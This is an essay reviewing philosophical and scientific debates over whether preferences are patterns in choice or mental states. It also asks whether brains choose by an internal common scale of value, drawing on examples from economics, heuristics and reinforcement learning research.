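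Their doctrine applies only to economics. An economist who accepts it can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean, like anyone else, that she has a certain attitude to red wine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view is broader and covers minds in general. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Spurrett cites him as the leading attributionist about such states, meaning that he thinks the conditions for ascribing a belief depend only on patterns in behaviour. On the same view of desires, a cat wants its dinner if treating it as wanting dinner captures the pattern in its behaviour. Spurrett adds that philosophers debated these ideas for decades mostly with beliefs in mind, and he doesn't expect their conclusions to carry over automatically to desires.

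### What attributionists gain

An attributionist can ascribe a currency to an agent without guessing how the agent works. This is useful because economists and biologists apply the theory of choice to very different things. Guala mentions laboratory mice whose willingness to work for different kinds of water fits a demand curve, and hermit crabs that, when given electric shocks, are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. In his example of a family, Vince prefers the mountains and Margie the sea, so they agree to spend half of every holiday in each place. An economist can give the family a utility function in which mountains and sea complement each other, although neither Vince nor Margie has such preferences.

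Beck reports several advantages that the philosopher Johanna Thoma claims for this view. If preferences are only patterns in choice, economists can keep their subject separate from psychology, ignore disputes about mental processes, and apply one theory to agents that decide in different ways. They also don't have to infer a hidden state that caused the agent's behavior.

Avoiding that inference doesn't make predictions more reliable. From the kiosk record alone, an economist can't predict whether a customer will switch when the tea gets bigger, as the shopper might, or keep choosing alphabetically. The attributionist can wait and add the new choices to the record, but until then the pattern fits either prediction.

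Beck argues that mentalists can have the other advantages too, if they adopt *functionalism*. A functionalist identifies a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Anything that fills the role counts, so a functionalist can ascribe a preference without knowing how a person's brain, or a committee's rules, fill it. But she must hold that something fills it, which an attributionist need not do.

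### Why choice reveals preference only together with belief

Guala gives an example of two men who make the same choice despite opposite preferences. Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he mistakenly believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes both are open, and goes there too. An observer who infers preferences from choices alone will conclude that both men prefer Bella Napoli, and will be wrong about Tony.

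The two men could match even more closely. Suppose that for each of them, walking to a closed restaurant is worth 0 and dinner at Bella Napoli is worth 6. Dinner at Vesuvio is worth 10 to Tony and 5 to Vincent. Tony thinks there is an even chance that Vesuvio is open, so going there has an expected value of 5 for him. Vincent is sure that it's open, so for him the expected value is also 5. Both men compare 5 with 6 and go to Bella Napoli, although they rank the restaurants in opposite orders.

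The observer might try to measure Tony's belief by offering him another choice, such as one between $20 if Vesuvio is open and $20 if it is closed. If Tony bets on "closed", he presumably thinks that is more likely. But the observer can conclude this only by assuming that Tony wants the money, which is an assumption about his preferences. Guala calls this a circle that the behaviourist has no satisfactory way out of, since the observer must know an agent's beliefs to infer preferences from behaviour, and must know the preferences to infer the beliefs. Savage's theorem derives both together, but it starts from preferences among uncertain prospects. To infer those preferences from choices, the observer must already know what the agent thinks each prospect offers.

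Samuelson's theory avoided the difficulty because it assumed that consumers have perfect information about what they are buying. Economists drop that assumption when they study decisions under uncertainty and games between several players, so they can't treat preference and choice as the same thing there. Their models in these fields often contain one function for an agent's preferences and another for its beliefs, and only the two together imply a choice.

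### Can attributionists make room for beliefs?

In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma accepts that economists must refer to beliefs but denies that this commits them to mental preferences. She argues that they need only a limited mentalism about the options an agent chooses between. As Beck presents her proposal, a description of the options must agree with what the agent believes about them, provided those beliefs are consistent. It must also include any feature the agent perceives that would affect the choice.

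Her proposal gives the right result for Tony. He thinks he is choosing between a dinner at Bella Napoli and a walk to a closed restaurant, so his choice shows that he prefers the dinner to the walk, but not how he ranks the two restaurants when both are open. Vincent thinks he is choosing between two dinners, so his choice shows which dinner he prefers.

Beck objects that Thoma doesn't explain why features that change the agent's choice belong in the description of an option and others do not. The obvious explanation, he argues, is that the agent's preferences respond to those features. Other philosophers have already proposed describing options by whatever features the agent's preferences respond to. Beck concludes that if the two proposals select the same features, Thoma has only relabelled the information about motives that she hoped to avoid.

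This objection is weaker than Beck suggests. An observer can find out whether a feature makes a difference by changing what the agent believes about it and watching what she does. The observer needs a way to find out her beliefs, but not a theory of her motives. If both proposals call for the same information, an attributionist can equally conclude that claims about what her preferences track were always about her choices. But Thoma gives up the idea that choices alone are enough, which makes her an attributionist about preferences and a limited mentalist about beliefs.

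Christopher Clarke defends behaviourism by arguing that "preference" is a technical term in economics, a defence Beck also discusses. On his account, when economists say that someone prefers falafel to kebab, they mean that she would choose falafel over kebab in certain circumstances. In everyday speech, preferences lead to choices only through beliefs, but a critic who assumes that economists use the word in the same way has already assumed that behaviourism is false.

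To complete this definition, an economist has to specify the circumstances, including the chooser's belief that the food in front of her is falafel. Beck draws here on Guala, who thinks such a definition brings back the psychological concepts behaviourists set out to eliminate. This is a serious problem for an economist who wants to use only choices as evidence. But someone who holds only that preferences are not inner states can admit beliefs into the circumstances and keep Clarke's definition.

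### Whether a pattern can explain a choice

Critics also object that a pattern can't explain the choices that make it up, just as the shopper's scores couldn't explain why she took coffee. They add that a good explanation should identify a cause, and a pattern in someone's choices doesn't cause them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that both objections assume a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She recommends a *unificationist* view, on which a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few general patterns. On this view, a ranking of three drinks explains a notebook of several hundred purchases, because we can derive every purchase from the ranking and a list of what was in stock.

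Beck considers a different reply he finds in Vredenburgh's article and in earlier work by Carl Craver and Anna Alexandrova. They suggest that patterns of choice can be causes on an *interventionist* account of causation, which says that one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. Choices can cause other choices in this sense. If someone had stopped Beck from turning on the gas, he wouldn't have chosen to light the stove.

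Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, then chooses a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads over one that gives her tea on heads. Expected utility theory connects these preferences through its independence axiom, by which she should prefer the chance of coffee if and only if she prefers coffee. An attributionist who wants a causal explanation might claim that her first choice caused her second. To test this, we have to change only the first choice, perhaps by guiding her hand to the tea. If the first choice were enough to determine the second, she would now choose the toss for tea. But whatever made her reach for coffee is still at work, so she will still choose the toss for coffee. Beck concludes that neither choice causes the other, and that both come from an underlying process.

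This is a strong argument against explaining one choice by another, but it doesn't affect the unificationist reply, which doesn't require the first choice to cause anything. Unificationists do have to reinterpret the economists who cite preferences as causes. Vredenburgh also offers a causal defence in a later article, *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024). She argues that behavioural preferences can explain behaviour well when different mechanisms could produce the same preference, when the agent's own preferences cannot be separated from the environment that produces the behaviour, and when the environment is a significant cause.

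An attributionist could also treat causal claims about preferences as claims about how a person's circumstances affect her choices. Beck allows that this is sometimes possible but thinks it loses something. In an example he takes from Guala, Tony and Vince both give no money to a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony gives nothing because he believes that nobody else will, and he is sorry that the fair won't take place. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. For the mentalist, Tony's regret is evidence that his preference depends on what he expects of others, so he might contribute if his neighbours did. An attributionist would discover the same difference if the neighbours started giving and only Tony joined in, but Beck argues that she would have no straightforward reason to treat his regret as evidence beforehand. She could learn from experience that people who express regret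 often change their behaviour, but she would be relying on a correlation that the mentalist can explain.

### Preferences and electrons

Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing preferences with things that physicists can't observe directly. An electron crossing a cloud chamber leaves a trail of water droplets, and physicists infer the electron from the trail. Few people think that a theory of electrons is a theory of droplets. Similarly, archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how ancient people lived. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Even if choices were the only possible evidence in economics, economic theories could still be about states of mind.

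To argue for mentalism, Dietrich and List first observe that the best theories of economic decision-making all contain preferences or beliefs, or mathematical relations that play those roles. They add that researchers in any normal science provisionally accept that the things their best theories are committed to exist, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. If economics is a normal science, economists should therefore accept that preferences correspond to something real. Dietrich and List consider that real thing mental because a state's role is part of what makes it mental, and a preference has the role of motivating an agent's actions.

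A critic can ask whether we should treat every part of a successful theory as real. Physicists use coordinates in their best theories without supposing that coordinates exist in the world as electrons do. The utility functions that the representation theorem provides could be equally useful and equally artificial. Dietrich and List agree that some features of a utility function, such as its zero point, need not correspond to anything. To show that the ranking itself corresponds to a mental state, they need a case in which treating it as real makes a difference.

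They acknowledge that the dispute makes little difference in the simplest case. If an observer knows what an agent would choose from every menu, without any uncertainty, and the choices are perfectly consistent, exactly one ranking fits them. The ranking then implies nothing about behaviour that the choices don't already imply, and one might see its reality as mainly a question for metaphysics. Attributionism is most attractive in this case.

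Dietrich and List discuss a less tidy case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the larger of two apples at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one. He politely takes the medium apple. When only the medium and small apples are offered, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits these choices, because he picks the medium apple over the small one when all three are offered, but the small one over the medium when only those two are. One explanation is that he ranks more complicated options, such as "the medium apple when a large one is available". Another is that a norm of politeness forbids him to take the largest apple, so he takes the best of the rest.

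Both explanations predict the same choices, but they involve different internal processes. If his ranking includes the context, he could be weighing manners and the size of the apple on a single scale. If he follows a rule, he excludes one apple out of good manners before comparing the others, and manners need not appear on any scale. Dietrich and List argue that the two processes may lead him to report different reasons, or to choose differently in situations nobody has yet observed. They recommend looking for such evidence rather than declaring that there is no fact about which process he uses.

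### Thoma's coffee drinker

Thoma has also argued that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be states of mind. In her example, as Beck reports it, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste. The next day she drinks tea before an important meeting because she expects it to make her less nervous. To describe both choices with one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting". But the woman need not think about meetings at all when she chooses coffee on the relaxed day. Thoma sees little evidence that people usually form such detailed attitudes before they choose, and concludes that we shouldn't look for them in the mind.

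Beck replies that a preference could be the whole process that leads her to coffee on one day and tea on the other. Much of it might be unconscious, and parts might be active only before meetings. Thoma anticipates this reply and argues that calling the process a preference explains nothing, because we can then say only that she chose coffee because she preferred it. Beck agrees that this would be a shallow explanation of a single choice. He thinks preferences are better at explaining large sets of choices, because they rule out every mechanism that couldn't produce the whole set.

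If we observe her only on relaxed days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything we have seen. Beck points out that this function adequately summarizes her actual choices but misdescribes her decision process, which would lead her to choose tea before a meeting. However, many attributionists define a preference by what someone *would* choose, so they can also reject the function because she would choose tea before a meeting. His example counts only against attributionists who consider only the choices an agent has actually made.

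If Beck's reply succeeds, it protects mentalism but gives little support to an internal scale. If a preference consists of everything that leads to a choice, it might include habits, memories and a tendency to worry about meetings. The reply does not require any part of this process to carry information about how much coffee or tea is worth.

### Why a real preference need not be a scale in the brain

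Dietrich and List also reject the view of the most radical neuroeconomists, who hope to replace explanations based on preferences with explanations based on brain processes. They accept that the physical facts determine all the others, including what a person wants, but deny that the best explanation must therefore be physical. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Hilary Putnam had argued that the relationship between brain states and mental states is too complicated for such a reduction to work. What the brain states of people with the same desire have in common may be hard to describe in terms of neurons.

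Dietrich and List illustrate the point with a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. Saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen is easier and more useful than tracing the signals from its senses through its brain to its muscles. If the cat then smells food in the living room, we can immediately predict from its desire and new belief that it will go there, whereas a neural explanation would need an enormous amount of new detail. Dietrich and List cite Dennett's intentional stance in support of this argument and share his view that desires belong to a different level of explanation from neurons, though they use it to defend the reality of mental states.

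They accept that brain recordings might help decide between two theories about a person's preferences, just as her own account of her reasons might. But they argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the mind with the brain, and so treat a good argument for leaving neuroscience out of economics as an argument for leaving out minds too.

For Dietrich and List, then, a person can really prefer coffee to tea even if no group of her nerve cells represents the value of either. Several arrangements could give the preference its role in motivating her. Her brain might assign each drink a value and compare the two values. It might store a separate judgement about each pair of drinks, without assigning a value to any single drink. Or the preference might depend on a process as diffuse as the one in Beck's reply to Thoma. Even if mentalists showed that she has preferences, a realist about internal scales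 would still have to show which of these arrangements she has.

### Guala's third option

Guala rejects both behaviourism and mentalism as general accounts of preference. He holds that preferences are *dispositions*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Salt is soluble because it dissolves when placed in water, and people knew this long before chemists could explain it with ions. Similarly, to say that Tony has a preference is to say that something about him leads him to choose in a certain way, given his beliefs and the available options. Guala calls this something the *causal basis* of the disposition. Unlike a strict behaviourist, he includes beliefs among the circumstances and holds that preferences cause behaviour.

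The same preference can have different causal bases at different times. After pepperoni pizza makes Tony ill, he refuses it on three occasions. The first time, he feels instinctive disgust. The second time, he feels nothing, but he remembers the illness and decides against the pizza. By the third time, he avoids it out of habit. Guala thinks it is correct to say that on all three occasions Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

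Sometimes the causal basis isn't psychological. Guala compares a man choosing between three cars with a university committee choosing between three job candidates. The man ranks the cars separately by comfort, speed and price, and each member of the committee ranks the candidates. The table gives each ranking from best to worst.

| Car buyer | Hiring committee |
|---|---|
| Comfort: X, Y, Z | First member: Smith, Jones, Brown |
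| Speed: Z, X, Y | Second member: Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Price: Y, Z, X | Third member: Jones, Brown, Smith |

To save effort, the buyer compares two cars at a time and takes the one that is better on more criteria. He prefers X to Y for its comfort and speed, Y to Z for its comfort and price, and Z to X for its speed and price. The committee compares two candidates at a time by majority vote, as the university's rules require. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. Both patterns form the same kind of cycle, so neither the buyer nor the committee has a pattern currency.

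The two cycles need different remedies. The buyer might overcome his by weighing the three criteria against one another. The committee's cycle comes from the voting rules, so helping individuals think more carefully will not remove it. Guala concludes that psychologists can explain people's preferences, but that explaining committees' preferences is a job for sociologists, and explaining robots' preferences is a job for engineers.

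Functionalists could accept nearly all of this. They also think that very different mechanisms can produce the same preference, and some, including List, are willing to ascribe mental states to groups. Guala admits that the disagreement is partly about words, since he uses "mental" for what psychologists study when they study human decisions. But he doubts that any single science of the mental could explain the preferences of humans, crabs, robots and committees. Without one, he argues, calling all their preferences mental would make little difference to scientific practice.

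His account also requires more than consistent choice as evidence of a preference. He thinks we know that mice and crabs have preferences because their behaviour changes systematically when experimenters vary the costs and benefits. A drug habit that didn't respond to costs at all would fall outside the theory of choice. By this test, the alphabetical customer has no preference for coffee over tea, since he takes coffee whatever the prices and sizes. But the account explains less. As Guala says, knowing that opium has the power to make people sleep doesn't tell us how it does so. Knowing that a shopper is disposed to choose coffee tells us just as little about the shopper's brain.

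### When two agents choose alike

Suppose the kiosk shopper chooses by an internal scale, with coffee at 3, tea at 2 and water at 1. Her twin sister has no scores. She has memorised an answer for each of the four menus that offer a choice: coffee if all three drinks are available, coffee if the choice is coffee or tea, coffee if it is coffee or water, and tea if it is tea or water. Suppose also that the twin's list covers every price, size and special offer the two will ever meet, and that they always choose alike.

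An attributionist thinks the sisters have the same currency. She doesn't deny that something different happens inside them, but she thinks this is a matter for psychologists and has no bearing on whether either has a currency. Gul and Pesendorfer would add that an economist has no reason to distinguish a theory of one sister from a theory of the other.

For a mentalist, the answer depends on more than the choices. If the sisters also gave the same reasons for choosing coffee and were equally disappointed when it ran out, Dietrich and List could say they had the same preference in different forms. If the twin took coffee with complete indifference, because she had once learned the list and never questioned it, they could say she was following a rule and didn't prefer coffee at all. If both sisters responded to costs and benefits in the same way, Guala would ascribe the same disposition to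 them and would expect psychologists to explain it differently in each case.

A realist about process currencies thinks that only the shopper has one, and predicts that internal changes would affect the sisters' choices differently. If a surgeon reduced the shopper's score for coffee from 3 to 0, she would stop choosing it from any of the three menus that include it. If the surgeon changed a single entry in her twin's list, the twin would choose differently from one menu and still choose coffee from the other two.

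## The case that choices are made without an overall value

The twin who chooses drinks from a memorised list is imaginary, but eliminativists think that real agents are often more like her than like her sister. To make this plausible, they have to describe how agents could choose well without an internal scale.

### Control without preferences

A hormone stops the sea slug from eating its own eggs while it is laying them, which is about as simple as a control mechanism can be. Spurrett points out that no reward could get the slug to eat them, so an economist or a behavioural psychologist wouldn't count its restraint as a choice.

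According to Spurrett, the philosopher Kim Sterelny made the much broader claim in 2003 that we can explain the patterns in most non-human animals' behaviour without supposing that they have anything like preferences, and that even in humans the machinery of preference is "incomplete". Part of the support for such views comes from a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down in 1894: never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it.

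Morgan's rule applies only when the simpler mechanism explains the behaviour. A hormone explains why the slug spares its eggs, but no fixed override explains why Shizgal and Conover's rats gave up sugar for a strong train of pulses but not for a weak one. Sterelny's claim about most animals therefore depends on how many of them make trade-offs as the rats did, and whether something simpler than a scale could produce those trade-offs.

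Some of the order in human choices may also come from outside the chooser. Spurrett mentions the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that patterns in people's economic choices depend heavily on the setting. If a supermarket prints the price per kilogram on every shelf label, customers can find the cheapest rice by comparing those prices, so their purchases may be more orderly than the thinking behind them.

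Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that brains do not, by default, represent value on a single cardinal scale and choose by it. They dispute what recordings of brain activity show, but much of their case is about how choice could work without such a scale. One example is a swarm of bees choosing a nest site. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, including size, sunlight and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and does so badly. If the site seems good enough, she returns and signals its quality to the others. Scouts then compete to recruit supporters for their sites, and the decision comes mostly from positive feedback, as supporters recruit more supporters.

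No bee works out the overall value of any site. But the scouts' signals carry some information about value, and the swarm's choice depends on those signals. That may be enough for a process currency in Spurrett's weak sense. Hayden and Niv use the example to warn that a variable inside a system can rise and fall with value without being a measure of overall value.

### Counting favourable comparisons

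In 2006 Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed *decision by sampling*, a theory of how people judge how good a quantity is, such as an income. According to the theory, a person thinks of a few other incomes and counts how many are lower than hers. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the example of someone who thinks of two lower incomes and six higher ones. Her income is higher than two of the eight, so its relative rank is 0.25, and that rank serves as her valuation. If she had thought of different incomes, her own might have ranked at 0.75.

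Versions of the theory for options with several attributes also count wins. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats and remembers five others she has seen. The first flat is cheaper than four of the five and larger than one, so it has five wins. The second is cheaper than two and larger than two, so it has four wins, and she takes the first. At each step she only needs to tell which of two rents is lower or which of two flats is larger. The first flat's rent could rise by $100 without affecting her choice, as long as it stayed below the same four rents.

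A realist could point out that she has ended up with a number for each flat and chosen the flat with the higher number. That number might qualify as a process currency on a broad definition, but it would be a peculiar one because it depends on which flats she happened to remember. On another day, she could rank the same two flats in the opposite order. The number also does not show how much cheaper or larger one flat is than another, and Sripada requires a currency to include that information.

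Sripada accepts that choosing by rank is a real alternative to his view, and he is prepared to test his view one area of life at a time. His claim therefore becomes many smaller claims, one for each area. Orderly choices among flats would support a scale of value for flats only if someone also showed that ranks explain those choices less well, and evidence about food choices could not show that.

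### One attribute at a time

Someone who uses the *priority heuristic* compares the options on the attribute she considers most important. If the difference is large enough, she takes the better option and stops. Otherwise she moves on to the next attribute.

Suppose a renter looks first at rent, treats any difference under $50 a month as too small to matter, and then goes by size.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
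|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 40 m² |
| B | $940 | 50 m² |
| C | $980 | 60 m² |

The rents of A and B differ by only $40, so she goes by size and takes B over A. She takes C over B for the same reason. The rents of A and C differ by $80, so she takes A over C because it is cheaper. Her choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them. If the three rents had been $900, $1,000 and $1,100, she would have taken the cheaper flat every time and passed any test of consistency. The same rule produces consistent choices among some flats and inconsistent ones among others, and she never works out what a flat is worth to her overall.

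Hayden and Niv report that the priority heuristic can explain many choices among gambles that economists find puzzling, including several kinds of cyclical choice. They also cite laboratory studies in which people chose what information to uncover. Participants tended to look at one attribute for all the options before moving to the next attribute, whereas someone working out each option's value would probably look at all of one option's attributes before moving to the next option.

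In the St. Petersburg game, an older puzzle about gambles, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins $1 if the first head comes on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each ending adds 50 cents to the average winnings (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4 and so on), so the average is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each extra dollar is worth less to a person the more she already has. Hayden and Niv object that if the value of extra money fell quickly enough to explain what people will pay, the same function would fail to predict their other choices. They say that rules that don't involve maximising value fit the data better. For instance, someone who went by what usually happens would offer very little, because three quarters of games pay $2 or less.

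Sripada replies that this leaves out an earlier decision, because something must first lead the renter to use the priority heuristic rather than another shortcut or a full comparison of the flats. Decades of research show that people switch methods to suit the problem. They tend to look at only one or two attributes when those are enough to identify the best option, but come closer to weighing everything when many attributes matter. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths explain this with a model in which people learn from experience how much each method is worth, given the quality of the resulting decisions and the time they take.

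Suppose that weighing everything would get the renter a flat worth 10 units but take time worth 4, while going by rent would get her one worth 9 and take time worth 1. Going by rent is the better method, since it leaves her with 8 units rather than 6. In a city where cheap flats have many hidden faults, going by rent might get her a flat worth only 5. That would leave her with 4 units, so she should weigh everything instead. Lieder and Griffiths compared their model with three simpler ones in four learning tasks, and Sripada reports that the results favoured theirs. He admits that the wider evidence on how people select their methods is not decisive.

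This reply creates a problem for the realist, because the scale now measures methods of choosing instead of flats. Sripada concedes that someone using a heuristic does not choose among the options directly on the basis of value, and he calls this an important exception to his view. The renter does need some information about magnitudes to use the priority heuristic, since she has to judge whether $80 is a large enough difference. But she never combines rent with size. She could have a scale for ways of choosing without having one for flats, so her choices of flats would be poor evidence of a scale for flats.

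Critics of the common currency view also leave something unexplained. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that many heuristics require the chooser to rank attributes by importance, which seems to involve comparing them on some higher standard. Since they reject any such standard, they have to assume the ranking comes from somewhere else, and they don't say where.

### Learning what to do

Temporal difference learning predicts the reward that will follow each action. *Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust the learner's tendency to perform each action according to how much reward follows, without first predicting that reward.

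A hypothetical rat gets 4 drops of juice for pressing a left lever and 1 drop for pressing a right one. At first it presses each lever half the time, and it keeps track of the average it gets in this box, which is 2.5 drops. In a simplified version of the method, each drop above or below the average raises or lowers the rat's chance of repeating the press by 2 percentage points. When the rat presses left, it gets 1.5 drops more than the average, so its chance of pressing left rises from 50% to 53%. When it then presses right, it gets 1.5 drops less than the average, so its chance of pressing right falls from 47% to 44%. After enough presses, it will choose the left lever almost every time.

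Since this rat keeps a running average, it uses a simple *actor-critic* method. The "actor" is the set of tendencies, and the "critic" is the estimate of how much reward to expect in the current situation. Hayden and Niv stress that the critic's estimate averages over all the available actions, so the rat never stores a value for the left lever or the right one. Once it has learned to press left every time, its tendencies don't show whether that lever gave 4 drops or 40.

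In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops. The learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always performs the third action. The fourth action is as good as the third, but it has the same weight as the worst.

Sripada illustrates the point with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a learner settles on a tendency of one third for each move, which is the best policy against a skilled opponent. If a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth -1 and a tie is worth 0, each move has an expected value of 0 against an opponent who does the same. Doubling the stakes would leave the tendencies at one third. If the learner also received 5 extra points for every round it played, the value of each move would rise from 0 to 5 but the tendencies would not change, so they show how often the learner makes a move without showing what the move is worth.

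Hayden and Niv cite evidence that people sometimes learn how much to favour one option over another without learning the value of each. In an experiment by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, participants chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Their behaviour suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions, whereas someone tracking the value of each should update them separately.

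Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then asked them to choose between the worse option in the rewarding pair and the better option in the punishing pair. People tended to choose the option from the punishing pair, even though it sometimes brought a punishment and the other, which sometimes brought a reward, was clearly worth more. Hayden and Niv suggest that the participants had learned to favour the option they chose and avoid the other, and kept those tendencies when the two appeared together.

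That result is strong evidence against the idea that people had stored each option's value on one absolute scale. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they had stored magnitudes of any kind. A person who recorded how far each option was above or below its pair's average would have a positive number for the better punishing option and a negative number for the worse rewarding one, and so would make the same mistake.

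There is similar evidence from animals. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compares two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward that followed a signal. One model learned values, and the other adjusted behaviour directly. Both had the same number of adjustable parameters, but the second model fitted the mice's behaviour significantly better.

### When the scale works only during learning

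One of Sripada's two replies to the argument from policy-gradient learning is that the learned tendencies do convey information about value, because they produce the most reward on average. But any set of instructions that works conveys information about value in this sense. The twin's list conveys that coffee is her best choice, even though it contains no values. The learned tendencies also lack the magnitudes that Sripada's own definition of a currency requires.

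His other reply is stronger. To adjust its tendencies, the rat has to compare the reward it received with its average reward. If one action leads to food and another to safety, it has to measure both rewards in the same units, or it can't tell which tendency to raise. Sripada concludes that every method of reinforcement learning uses a common currency, although some use it only during learning. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) similarly argues that policy-gradient methods need to represent value to learn, but not to act.

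Hayden and Niv had already accepted part of this. They agree that models of reinforcement learning presuppose rewards in a common currency, but say these rewards need not be consistent in the way economists require. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an agent's present choices are "based on value" if a scale shaped its tendencies in the past.

By Spurrett's definition, a process currency must inform the selection of actions. Suppose a surgeon removed everything that registers and compares rewards from the brain of the trained rat. The rat would learn nothing new but would go on pressing the left lever. A second rat that chose by stored predictions of reward would have no basis for choosing if it lost those predictions. Someone who only watched the two trained rats press the lever before surgery couldn't tell them apart. If the scale worked only during learning, the animal's present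 choices are at most evidence that it once had a scale, and can't show that it consults one now.

*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* argues that the need for value comes from the goal the standard theory sets for the learner, whichever method the learner uses to reach it. A researcher who models an animal as maximising total reward has therefore already assumed that its rewards add up on one scale. This assumption gains support if such models predict behaviour better than rival models, and Sripada acknowledges that there are rivals. On one account of habit, for example, an animal tends to repeat an action simply because it has often performed it before. Reward might affect which action it performed at first, but repetition alone would strengthen the habit.

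### Choosing which system to follow

Most researchers agree that brains contain several systems for guiding action, which raises the question of what happens when they conflict. In Sripada's example, one system uses a model of the world to calculate that option A is worth 12 units and option B is worth 4. Another has learned by a policy-gradient method to do B. The second system produces an action without assigning it a value, so there is no number to compare with the first system's 12 and 4.

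Sripada's solution is that the agent can judge which system is better to follow, instead of which option is better. It can estimate this from each system's past accuracy, speed and required effort. If the calculating system has usually been right and there is plenty of time, the agent follows it and chooses A. If the agent is in a hurry and its habits have served it well, it follows them and chooses B.

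Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found that people relied more on the calculating system when accuracy could earn them more, but only in tasks where calculation improved accuracy. If people simply thought harder whenever the stakes were high, they would have done so in the other tasks too. The result is what we would expect if they weighed the benefits of calculation against the effort it takes.

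As with heuristics, the drawback is that this scale compares sources of advice rather than options. A manager might know exactly how far to trust each of two advisers and have no opinion of her own about the projects they recommend. Spurrett's definition concerns information about the value of options, which an agent that only rated its systems would not have. Sripada also leaves open when the rating happens. The agent might select a system before evaluating any option, then let only that system produce a recommendation.

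### Job candidates and missing trade-offs

Walasek and Brown argue that people can compare things only with respect to a *covering value*, a standard that suits the situation, and that there is no universal standard above these. Suppose a university is choosing between two applicants. One has an h-index of 62, which is a measure of how often other researchers cite her work, and an average teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The first is better as a researcher and the second as a teacher. In Walasek and Brown's view, there is no further scale of academic quality on which the first applicant's 22-point advantage in h-index either outweighs or doesn't outweigh her 3-point disadvantage in teaching.

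One objection is that people often make such choices, and sometimes find them easy. The psychologist Jonathan Baron imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise the chance of a miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, and Baron takes this as a sign that she can trade one risk off against the other. Walasek and Brown reply that she could make the same choice by following a rule without trade-offs, such as ignoring any risk that small, as the renter ignored a difference of $40.

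Their positive evidence comes largely from *context effects*, in which adding or removing an option changes how people choose among the others. Sripada describes one called the *similarity effect*. Candidate A has an excellent personality and a weak work ethic, candidate B is the reverse, and people choose them about equally often. Then a third candidate, S, applies, who is very similar to A but has a slightly better personality and a slightly worse work ethic. B still gets about half the choices, while A and S split the other half, so A's share drops from about 50% to about 25%.

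Walasek and Brown argue that a common currency would fix how much personality it takes to make up for a given weakness in work ethic. Candidate S's application doesn't change anything about candidates A and B, so it shouldn't change how they compare. Yet people chose A and B equally often before S applied, and chose B twice as often as A afterward.

The similarity effect is weaker evidence that choices are made without an overall value than it seems, because a group can show it even if every member has a fixed ranking. Suppose the 100 choices come from 100 people. Fifty care most about work ethic and rank B first. The other fifty care most about personality and rank both A and S above B, half of them putting A first and half S. Without S, A and B get 50 votes each. Adding S leaves B with 50 and splits the other 50 evenly between A and S, even though no one's ranking has changed.

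The *attraction effect*, which Walasek and Brown also discuss, is harder to explain this way. Here the new candidate is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, and her application makes people more likely to choose A. Fixed rankings can't produce this, since anyone who ranks A first among the three must already have ranked A above B.

Walasek and Brown suggest that the added option changes which covering value people have in mind. They predict that context effects would disappear if experimenters told people what to care about, such as a phone's battery life. But this was a thought experiment, and a person with a single scale might also choose consistently when told to ignore everything except the battery. They also cite experiments in which people choosing between apartments had the option to say they "cannot compare" them, and did so almost 20% of the time. This suggests that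 people sometimes feel they have no common standard, although someone who had a scale but found it hard to use might give the same answer.

### Why ranks lead to reversals

If two covering values have no common measure, there is little point in recording how far apart the options are on each. Three units of economy can't be weighed against six units of performance, so ranking the options on each value works just as well. Walasek and Brown use this to explain why people rely so much on ranks, and then show that ranks can lead to inconsistent choices. They can produce a cycle like the one in the choices of Guala's car buyer, who compared cars by counting the criteria on which each was better.

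Another is a reversal. In one of their examples, a person ranks three apartments on seven attributes and chooses the one that ranks first on the most attributes. Apartment 1 is best for location, facilities and lighting, apartment 2 for rent and parking, and apartment 3 for size and decoration, so the person chooses apartment 1. Then someone else rents apartment 2. Apartment 3 had been second for rent and parking, so it now ranks first on both and beats apartment 1 by four attributes to three. Neither apartment has changed, and the person has followed the same rule throughout.

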